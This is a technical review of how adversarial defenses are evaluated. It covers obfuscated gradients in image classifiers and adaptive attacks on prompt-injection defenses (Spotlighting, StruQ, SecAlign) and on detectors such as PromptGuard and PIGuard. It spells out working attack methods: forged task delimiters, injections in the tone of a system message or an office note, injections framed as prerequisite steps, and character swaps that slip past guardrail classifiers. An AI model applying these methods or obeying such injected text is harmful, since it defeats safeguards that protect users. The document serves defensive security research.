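Athalye and colleagues found the same kind of failure in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses they re-tested, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. The seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defense, whereas a distilled network acquires its useless gradients in training. Their attacks got past six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had stated. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial images, and their claims held.

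The seven defenses hid the gradient in three ways, and each way called for a different attack.

#### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when part of the defense has a derivative that does not exist or points the wrong way. For example, suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing it to the classifier. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the gradient at 110 is zero, as if changing the pixel had no effect. But 113 becomes 128, so an attacker who may move the value by only 8 can change the classifier's input by 32. PGD will never make this change because it follows the gradient.

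Athalye and colleagues solved the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the image through the real defense, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defenses clean up an image with some function $g$ that returns nearly the same image, so the simplest replacement is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

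$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example, the attack computes the gradient for the rounded image, where the pixel is 96. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the original pixel from 110 to 113, and on the next pass the classifier receives 128. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The attack must still use the real defense in the forward direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times weaker against another.

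One of the defenses they broke this way was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten thresholds, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers wanted the network to respond less linearly because they thought linear behaviour makes adversarial images easy to construct. They could not run ordinary PGD on zeros and ones, so they wrote their own attack and trained the network to resist it. Athalye and colleagues built a stronger attack by replacing the thresholds with ramps in the backward direction. Because the network had been trained against the weaker attack, it kept only 30% accuracy, less than the 47% that the same kind of training gives on ordinary pixels.

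Another group of defenses compressed the image as a JPEG or rebuilt it from patches of clean images. Their developers could not break them with white-box attacks and attributed much of this robustness to randomness that the attacker could not see. Attacks that treated the transformation as if it did nothing, and averaged over any randomness, reduced the strongest of these defenses to 0% accuracy.

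#### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. The gradient then depends on those choices, so a step that raises the loss in one run may lower it in the next.

The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ is a random transformation, the attack maximizes the average loss over many draws of $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

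$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big],$$

so the attack can draw several transformations at each step and take the mean of their gradients. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Ten draws leave about a third of it.

Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's internal values at random. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step based on a single random draw. An attack that used ten draws per step reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

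Another defense rescaled each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gave 12,528 possible patterns. The developers attacked a small fixed set of patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues avoided going through all 12,528 by drawing new patterns at every step, which also kept the attack from specializing in a few of them. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier was wrong in ten out of ten runs.

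#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A third group of defenses ran a long computation on every image before classifying it. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to replace the image with a nearby one to which the model assigns a higher probability. Its developers argued that adversarial images lie in low-probability regions, so moving to a more probable image would remove the attack.

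Computing a gradient through such a process means multiplying one factor for each stage. If each of 1,000 stages shrinks the gradient by 10%, about $10^{-46}$ of it remains, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If each stage enlarges it by 10%, it grows by a factor of about $10^{41}$. The PixelDefend paper considered an attack through the whole process impractical for this reason and because of the computation required.

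Reparameterization avoids the long computation by searching only among images that the defense would leave alone. Defense-GAN is a good case for it. This defense has a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit, and it replaces each input with the closest picture that $G$ can produce. An attacker can therefore search over $z$ directly and minimize

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot \ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

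where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the picture wrong. Because $G(z)$ is already a picture that $G$ can produce, a perfect replacement step would not change it. The search has to compute a gradient through $G$ only once per step. It succeeded on every digit with changes about 1.5 times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier.

Reparameterization defeated the idea behind Defense-GAN, but the real system does not find the closest picture exactly. It changes even the pictures that $G$ produced, and this small error was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real system and reduced its accuracy to 55%, so they count the defense as only partly broken. They used BPDA against PixelDefend from the start.

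| Defense | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Best image transformation | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and placement | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

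The rows differ in dataset and budget, so they show how far each defense fell short of its claim, but not how the defenses rank. The developers were not obviously careless. Several had run iterative attacks and written new ones for their own defense, but they stopped when those attacks failed and did not find out why.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of test result that should make an evaluator suspect the attack instead of trusting the defense:

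- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack that works properly does at least as well, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Images that fooled another network reduced the trained thermometer network to 67% accuracy, while its developers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
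- **An attack without a budget still fails on some images.** With unlimited changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so success must be able to reach 100%. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack had succeeded on fewer than 5% of images.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.**
- **A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.**

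Each of these results is nearly impossible if the attack is working. But an attack can perform poorly without producing any of the five, and Athalye and colleagues wrote that the list might not cover every case of masked gradients.

Researchers who proposed later defenses nevertheless ran the five checks, found nothing suspicious, and concluded that their robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the checklist this way and give a counterexample, a defense called parametric noise injection. It adds random noise inside the network, in amounts that the network learns during training. In its developers' tests, it showed none of the five signs.

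Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise. At a budget of 4/255, an ordinary image classifier kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD without noise and 60.6% with noise in its weights. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type that they tried.

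The figures also suggest why the checks missed the problem. Ten steps of PGD still reduced the noisy network's accuracy more than one step did (to 60.6%, compared with 71.2%), so the first warning sign was absent. The noise made the gradient less reliable but still usable. The checks are much better at catching an attack that has stopped working than one that has only become weaker. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks but warn that even this will not reveal every case.

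### Spotlighting and sandwiching

The simplest defenses against prompt injection change only the text around the untrusted data. Spotlighting marks part of the input with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat it, so that the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, in case the model has lost track of it.

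Nasr and colleagues tested both defenses on 80 cases, first with AgentDojo's strongest fixed template and then with their evolutionary search. They ran the test on four models, one of them the specially trained Meta SecAlign, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed template first and that of the search second:

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
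|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

Nasr and colleagues mention static attack success rates as low as 1% for these defenses. That figure comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which let through only 5% of the attacks without Spotlighting. The difference is about three of the 80 test cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate from 30% to 28%, so even the weak test showed almost no benefit there. The 1% therefore mostly reflects the strength of the underlying model.

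The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test could not have distinguished the three set-ups. The adaptive search did show a difference for Spotlighting, which reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop unlikely to come from chance in the choice of cases. Sandwiching reduced it only to 69%, which could be noise. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would also bring high success rates against this model, but they did not test this. On present evidence, Spotlighting probably makes GPT-5 Mini somewhat harder to attack, but it has no measurable effect on the other three models once the attacker adapts.

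The successful attacks help explain this. A common one presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, and may even support the attack, because the model carries out the malicious step in order to fulfill the request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defenses. Contestants in their public competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

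A stronger fixed attack would have been enough to raise doubts about these defenses. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tested similar measures on a small Llama model with a text that forges the end of the user's task and the start of a new one. This attack succeeded in 96% of cases without a defense. Putting delimiters around the data lowered the rate only to 85%, and a warning in the prompt only to 83%, while repeating the request after the data lowered it to 39%. The attack used no optimization, and an attacker can produce it in seconds.

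### StruQ

Chen and colleagues proposed StruQ as a more thorough solution. It keeps the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate fields, then combines them with markers that no outsider can write.

The first is a filter that deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of StruQ's reserved tokens, which mark the start of the instruction, the data and the response. The filter repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one match can create another. For example, deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat".

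For the second part, training, Chen and colleagues took a standard collection of instructions with good answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they changed only the examples that came with data. They inserted an instruction from another example into that data, sometimes after text made to look like the end of the real task. The correct answer was still the answer to the original instruction, so the model learned to decide whether to follow an instruction by where it appeared in the text. The inserted instructions were ordinary ones, so the researchers didn't have to write attacks by hand.

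They tested StruQ on 208 cases in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed word. Two small models gave similar results:

| Attack | Llama, no defense | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Tree of Attacks, in which another language model rewrites the text | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG, with access to gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

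StruQ's near-zero rates come from handwritten attacks. Chen and colleagues reported the GCG results themselves, in both the introduction and the tables, and wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure. This was better practice than in most 2018 papers on image defenses. Chen and colleagues also tested their filter against imitations of the real markers that changed the capitals, the spacing or a letter. None of the nine variants succeeded in more than 1% of cases.

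That last test was adaptive, but it covered only the attack that Chen and colleagues had reason to worry about, in which the attacker imitates the markers. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and gave it a description of StruQ. It learned to write ordinary sentences in the tone of a system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. These sentences contained no forbidden markers for the filter to delete, and placing them in front of the data succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. StruQ's threat model lets the attacker change the data in any way, so it includes this attack, and the defense is broken.

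StruQ had also reported the same mistake in another group's defense, BIPIA, which adds markers and trains the model on examples of attacks. The strongest handwritten attack succeeded in 7% of BIPIA's own test cases. On StruQ's test cases, a simple text telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded 54% of the time, and GCG succeeded every time.

### SecAlign

Eight months after StruQ, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, offered an explanation for its weakness against GCG. StruQ's training minimizes

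$$L_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x),$$

where $x$ is a text that contains an injection and $y_w$ is the answer to the real instruction. This makes the right answer more probable but does little about any particular wrong one. A classifier with ten labels has only nine wrong answers, and raising the probability of the correct label pushes them all down. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, so $y_w$ can gain probability while $y_l$, the answer to the injected instruction, loses very little.

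SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For each attacked text the model sees both answers, and the training rewards it for preferring $y_w$ over $y_l$. The pairs need no human labels, because the undesired answer is simply the correct answer to the instruction that was inserted. The loss is a standard one, direct preference optimization:

$$L_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-b\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

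Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $b$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\log p(y_l\mid x)$ then falls by 30 while $p(y_w\mid x)$ stays the same, the loss drops to about 0.05. On a small Llama model, SecAlign lowered the average log probability of the injected answer to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ, without making the desired answers less probable.

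Handwritten attacks against SecAlign succeeded in 0% of cases on the standard test. Chen and colleagues also ran three methods that optimize the injected text, including GCG, and reported the highest success rate of the three. On two models that already followed instructions well, SecAlign reduced that rate from 89% to 1% and from 97% to 8%, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. They called the result a great surprise and suggested that securing language models against prompt injection might prove possible, unlike securing classifiers against adversarial images, but acknowledged that untested future attacks might evade SecAlign.

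One of their own tables already contained a less favourable result. The standard test placed the same injected command at the end of the data in every case. On a larger benchmark with 9,100 different injected tasks, a handwritten attack succeeded in 11% of cases when placed at the beginning of the data and 6.5% when placed at the end. The 0% figure therefore depended partly on using the same short command every time and placing it where injected commands appeared in the training examples.

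Chen and colleagues supported their main result with a plot of the GCG loss, which they took as evidence of robustness. Against an undefended model and against StruQ, the loss quickly fell close to zero. Against SecAlign it stayed high, ending above the value at which the search on StruQ had started. But the curve would look the same whether no harmful text of that length exists or such texts exist and GCG cannot find them in 500 steps. The same was true of the loss curves for image defenses that PGD could not break.

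### Later attacks on both defenses

Several groups found such texts in 2025. Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to both defenses in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Narisetty and colleagues rated the attack's success on a scale from 0 to 1. On one benchmark it scored about 1.00 against StruQ and 0.88 against SecAlign. On another, it scored between 0.80 and 1.00 against StruQ and 0.46 against SecAlign. SecAlign was the stronger defense on both, but its results differed so much between benchmarks that a single figure for its robustness would mean little. Even SecAlign's lower score, 46%, is far above the 1% and 8% in the original paper.

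A second attack steers the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of earlier text influences the next word. *May I have your Attention* (2025) describes SecAlign as resisting almost all injections that GCG produces, and therefore uses a different method of search. GCG uses only the final output, which for a SecAlign model is so far from the attacker's target that most single-word changes barely help. Narisetty and colleagues report success rates of up to 85–95% across StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, on prompts that the attack had not used in its search.

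Checkpoint-GCG, another attack from 2025, uses intermediate versions of the model saved during the defense's training. A model becomes resistant gradually, and its developers usually save such versions along the way. The attack optimizes a text against an early version that is still easy to fool, then uses the result as the starting point for the next version, and so on up to the final model. Outside attackers would rarely have the intermediate versions, so this is better evidence that harmful texts exist than that they will find them. For judging SecAlign's loss curve, existence is what matters. GCG had started from a poor position, and the same kind of search succeeded from a better one.

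All of these attacks except the reinforcement learning one use the model's weights, which SecAlign's stated threat model allows. It gives the attacker white-box access and does not limit the length of the injected text. Chen and colleagues remarked that real attackers usually lack such access, which is true for commercial models but not for open ones.

### How far the comparison with images goes

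When GCG stalled against SecAlign and an earlier attack stalled against thermometer encoding, the developers of each defense wrongly concluded that it was robust. Athalye and colleagues objected in 2018 to evaluations that limit the attacker's computation. If two defenses are equally easy to break, one that takes ten seconds per attack is not more robust than one that takes one second. GCG takes over 30 minutes per case, according to SecAlign's developers, so the temptation to stop early is much greater for text.

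The failure had a different cause, though. Thermometer encoding and random resizing damaged the gradient, while StruQ and SecAlign leave it intact because the trained model is still an ordinary network, with no rounding, random choices or long loop to differentiate through. Their training moved the model's starting behaviour further from what the attacker wants, and GCG, which changes one token at a time, had trouble covering the distance. An attacker therefore needs a better search method, since there is no hidden gradient to recover with BPDA or EOT.

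The search was weak even before anyone defended against it, but the usual check, confirming that an attack works on an undefended model, did not reveal this. The check is informative for images, where a classifier that easily withstands random noise may drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, but it is nearly worthless for text. GCG succeeded against the undefended Llama model in 97% of cases, but the best handwritten text had already succeeded in 96%. Attacking a model that obeys almost any instruction does not test whether an optimizer can find difficult attacks. GCG clearly did better than the handwritten attacks only against StruQ, by 58% to 1%, and the attacker without gradients did better still there.

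That last result would have been one of the five warning signs on an image classifier, since a black-box attack beat a white-box one. It is hard to interpret for language models, because the defense may be hiding its gradients or GCG may only be making poor use of them. The warning sign about unlimited budgets does not help either. On an image classifier, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the entire image, so any failure must come from a weak attack. In prompt injection, the user's instruction stays in the text however much the attacker adds, and a successful injection may not exist for every case. An evaluator whose attack has stalled at 8% therefore cannot expect a larger budget to raise it to 100%, and has little choice but to try a different attack.

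## Detectors that try to recognize an attack

Spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign try to make the model ignore planted instructions. A detector is a separate model or statistical test that checks each input and flags suspicious ones so that the program can reject them. Researchers on adversarial images turned to detectors around 2016, after most attempts to label altered images correctly had failed. Recognizing that an image had been altered seemed easier than working out what it originally showed.

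### Ten detectors for altered images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first ignores the detector, which is how most developers had tested. The second knows the detector completely, and the third knows the method but has to train a copy of it on other data. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10.

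An attacker who knows about the detector wants two things at once, a wrong label and no alarm. Carlini and Wagner merged the two goals by building a function $G$ that behaves like a classifier with one extra label, "attack":

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases} Z_i(x) & \text{for each ordinary label } i\\[2pt] (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x) & \text{for the label "attack"}\end{cases}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for label $i$, and $D(x)$ is the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8, for "cat". If $D$ is 0.5, the attack label scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is higher than "cat". If $D$ is −0.5, it scores 4, and "cat" remains the highest. An attacker who wants the label "dog" can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$, because "dog" gets the highest score only if the image fools the classifier and the detector doesn't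 flag it. Multiplying by the top score keeps all the outputs of $G$ at a similar size. If they differed by several orders of magnitude, no setting of the attack would balance them and the search would fail.

Three of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on adversarial images. On digits, two of them caught 98% or more of the images from an attacker who ignored them. When the attacker designed images to evade them, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. On photographs, the same two could catch 70% of altered images only by also flagging 40% of clean ones. The third network took its input from the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time with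 invisible changes.

Another three relied on principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the images in a collection vary along them. Altered digits gave unusual weight to the last patterns, which seemed to offer a way to detect them. Carlini and Wagner found that this happened because the attacks had put small values in the border of the digit images, where the pixels are nearly always exactly zero. An attacker can easily avoid changing those pixels. The difference disappeared in photographs, which have no such border.

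Two detectors compared images statistically with clean ones. One tested whole batches, and it missed a batch of 100 altered digits and even one of 10,000 altered photographs. The other, kernel density estimation, measured how close an image's internal representation lay to those of training images with the same label. On digits, it forced the attacker to make changes nearly twice as large, which people could begin to notice. On photographs, it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than their originals.

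The last two detectors changed the classifier's computation. One blurred the image first, which gave no protection because an attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the network. The other ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. The attack on $G$ failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's output varied too much in size for the search to work. They replaced the objective with the average loss over many fixed random versions of the network, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs it needed changes about five times as large as usual, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

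An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported a detector that catches 60% of white-box attacks. The choice of dataset could mislead just as badly, since the most effective detector on digits was useless on photographs. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked developers to test on more than digits, attack their own detectors, and report how many attacks the detectors catch while flagging no more than 1% of clean images. In 2021, critics of *RobustBench* still based their argument on detecting images made by attackers who had ignored the detector.

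### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that gives readers reason to doubt claims of robust detection before anyone has built an attack. Suppose a detector is robust up to a perturbation size $e$, meaning that it accepts the clean image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance $e$. Then one can build a classifier that is robust up to $e/2$ and never rejects an image.

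The classifier runs the detector on the input $\hat{x}$, which may be an altered version of a clean image $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns its label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always finds something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ it finds cannot be far from the clean one:

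$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\;\le\; \tfrac{e}{2}+\tfrac{e}{2}=e$$

A robust detector gives the right label to every image it accepts within distance $e$ of the original, so the label of $x'$ is right. By the same argument, a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier because, like an exhaustive attack, it would have to search far too many candidate images. Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best classifiers reached about 79%. Anyone who would doubt that classifier's accuracy has equal reason to doubt the detector's.

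The implied result would be no surprise if a slow classifier were much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr grants that nobody has settled this but gives evidence against it. Adversarially trained networks already classify every attacked training image correctly but fail on new images, so they seem to lack data more than computing power. His construction uses no more training data than the detector did.

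He applied the test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector for photographs claimed 75% robust accuracy, which implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a perturbation size where the best existing one reached 30%. Another claimed robustness on digits to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can replace a 3 with a genuine 8, so no detector could be as robust as its developers reported. Developers had tested most of the 14 only against fixed attacks.

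Results for certified defenses, which come with a proof of robustness, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Detection is therefore easier than classification, but detectors appear to tolerate changes only about twice as large as classifiers do.

The proof doesn't carry over to prompt injection because it requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and an attacker who stays within a set distance of the original input. Tramèr notes that even adversarial patches, which cover part of an image with an arbitrary pattern, fall outside the proof when researchers measure them by the number of adjacent pixels changed. One could measure the distance between two texts by counting edits, but an attacker who writes a whole email is not limited to a few edits of an innocent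 one. Developers of text detectors therefore can't use the proof to check their claims.

### Classifiers trained on known injections

The common detectors for prompt injection are small classifiers built on BERT, a type of language model that converts a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. The developers add a final step that turns these numbers $h(x)$ into a probability that the text is an attack,

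$$p(x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in SecAlign's loss, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts the whole network on labelled examples. It lowers $-\log p(x)$ for known injections and jailbreaks, and $-\log(1-p(x))$ for harmless texts. In use, the program withholds a text from the agent if $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms.

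Three detectors of this kind are Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, and PIGuard, which is designed to reduce false alarms on harmless text. They differ in size and training data. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders know little about how it works and can only test how it responds.

*LlamaFirewall* (2025) introduces PromptGuard 2, which comes in two sizes. The larger model has 86 million parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and runs on an ordinary processor. PromptGuard 2 targets explicit techniques, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, because these are repetitive and follow recognizable patterns. *LlamaFirewall* contrasts them with goal hijacking, whose wording is less regular.

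### Results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues tested all four detectors on AgentDojo. They ran the benchmark's strongest fixed template and then their evolutionary search, which received the detector's score and verdict as feedback. Each cell below gives the share of user tasks that the agent solved without an attack, then the success rate of the fixed template, then that of the search:

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
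|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 30% / 100% | 57% / 35% / 100% | 72% / 0% / 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% / 15% / 90% | 29% / 31% / 94% | 42% / 0% / 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% / 0% / 71% | 31% / 1% / 61% | 54% / 0% / 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% / 26% / 94% | 58% / 35% / 99% | 77% / 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% / 28% / 90% | 51% / 33% / 82% | 61% / 0% / 56% |

Unlike StruQ or SecAlign, most of these detectors did poorly even in the static test. PromptGuard and Model Armor let through nearly every fixed attack that had worked without them. This is roughly what one would expect from PromptGuard's stated aim, since the template is written to look like a message from the user and need not contain an explicit override. PromptGuard also barely reduced utility, because it seldom intervened.

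PIGuard stopped the fixed template almost completely, and the search did worse against it than against any other detector, though it still succeeded in 71% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini solved only 38 of the 97 user tasks with PIGuard, compared with 72 without a detector. A detector that withholds more text will stop more attacks even if it is no better at recognizing them, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from its false alarms. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would survive if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. With GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard reduced the search's success rate to 49%, but Spotlighting reduced it to 47% with no loss of utility.

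Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded more often with Protect AI (81%) than without it (75%), but the two figures cover different cases. Protect AI sometimes mistook the secret an attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues left out those cases, in which no attack could have succeeded.

The detectors did make attacks slower to find. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 queries without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one. The extra queries are a real burden for an attacker who has to send every attempt to the victim. They matter much less to an attacker who can download the detector and test texts against it in private, as anyone can with Protect AI, PIGuard and PromptGuard.

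Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes describing a routine procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors cannot flag such text, especially out of context, without many more false alarms. If the head teacher emails the school secretary asking her to rename Friday's meeting, a classifier that sees only that sentence cannot distinguish it from the same request from the caterer, because the words could be identical. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so an image classifier has the information it needs to give the right answer. But whether a request is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, which these detectors aren't told.

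### More successes with a detector than without

In the public contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, entrants often had a higher success rate when a detector was present. With PromptGuard, the rate was higher on five of six model configurations, including xAI's Grok 4, where it was 8.9% with the detector and 1.5% without. With Protect AI's detector, the rate was higher on four of six configurations, in one case 32.5% compared with 12.8% without the detector, and it stayed at 0.0% on the two GPT-5 configurations.

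As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the higher rates probably reflect who took part and which texts they reused. The contest also tested each detector on only one pair of user task and attacker task. It tested the undefended agent on the same pair, so a difficult task cannot explain the difference, but a result from one pair reveals little about others. It is reasonable to conclude that the detectors did not prevent people from succeeding on these tasks, but not that they made the agents weaker.

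### Changing the letters or the words

A text can also evade a detector through its spelling. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors. The group, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, took 476 injections from a public collection and altered them in two ways. Twelve techniques changed the characters, for example by replacing letters with similar-looking ones. Eight methods from earlier research on text classifiers found the words that most influenced the verdict and replaced or misspelled them. Five of the detectors are meant for injections:

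| Detector | Unaltered injections flagged | Evasion by changed characters | Evasion by changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 99% | 88% | 15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.9% | 70% | 3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 59% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84% | 20% | 68% |

The evasion rates are averages over all the techniques of each kind, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve with the best one. The most effective character technique evaded the detectors every time. No detector did well against both changed characters and changed words. Meta's Prompt Guard was nearly immune to changed words but failed on changed characters, while the second version of Protect AI's detector had the opposite weakness. A developer who tested only one kind of alteration could have mistakenly reported that a detector was robust.

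Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector labelled the altered text benign. This count includes injections the detector would have missed without any alteration, and Azure Prompt Shield and the first Protect AI detector missed many of these. An altered text may also stop working as an injection. In one published example, a word replacement turned a request for "sensitive" information into a milder request for "specific" information. The researchers checked some altered texts for this problem, but they acknowledge that they did not measure it rigorously.

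The study identifies a weakness that image detectors do not have in the same form. A large language model can often read misspelled, encoded and oddly formatted text because it saw a great deal of it in training. The small classifier in front of it may not be able to, so an attacker can write in a form that only the large model understands.

Keeping a detector's weights private gives limited protection. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, so Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's public detector to find which words most influenced its verdict, altered those words, and sent the resulting texts to Azure. The evasion rate on injections rose for seven of the eight methods of altering text, in one case from 65% to 73%. Similarly, in 2017 Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of a detector of adversarial images on different data, and attacks designed for the copy fooled the original 98% of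 the time.

### Surface cues

If a classifier learns from examples in which the attacks share certain words, it can separate them from harmless texts by those words alone. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for this using only harmless text, so that every flag was a false alarm. They ran five detectors on about 4,000 ordinary texts, on 113 harmless texts that contained words typical of attacks, and on the same 113 texts with those words removed:

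| Detector | Ordinary texts flagged | With attack-like words | Same texts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the better test, because their texts differ only in the words that the researchers removed. For Protect AI, those words accounted for more than half of the false alarms on the 113 texts. For Lakera Guard they accounted for only about a fifth, so the detector must also have reacted to something else. PromptGuard 2 seldom flagged the texts, with or without the words. Its developers had aimed it at explicit attack phrases, and this caution also meant that it stopped almost nothing in the AgentDojo tests.

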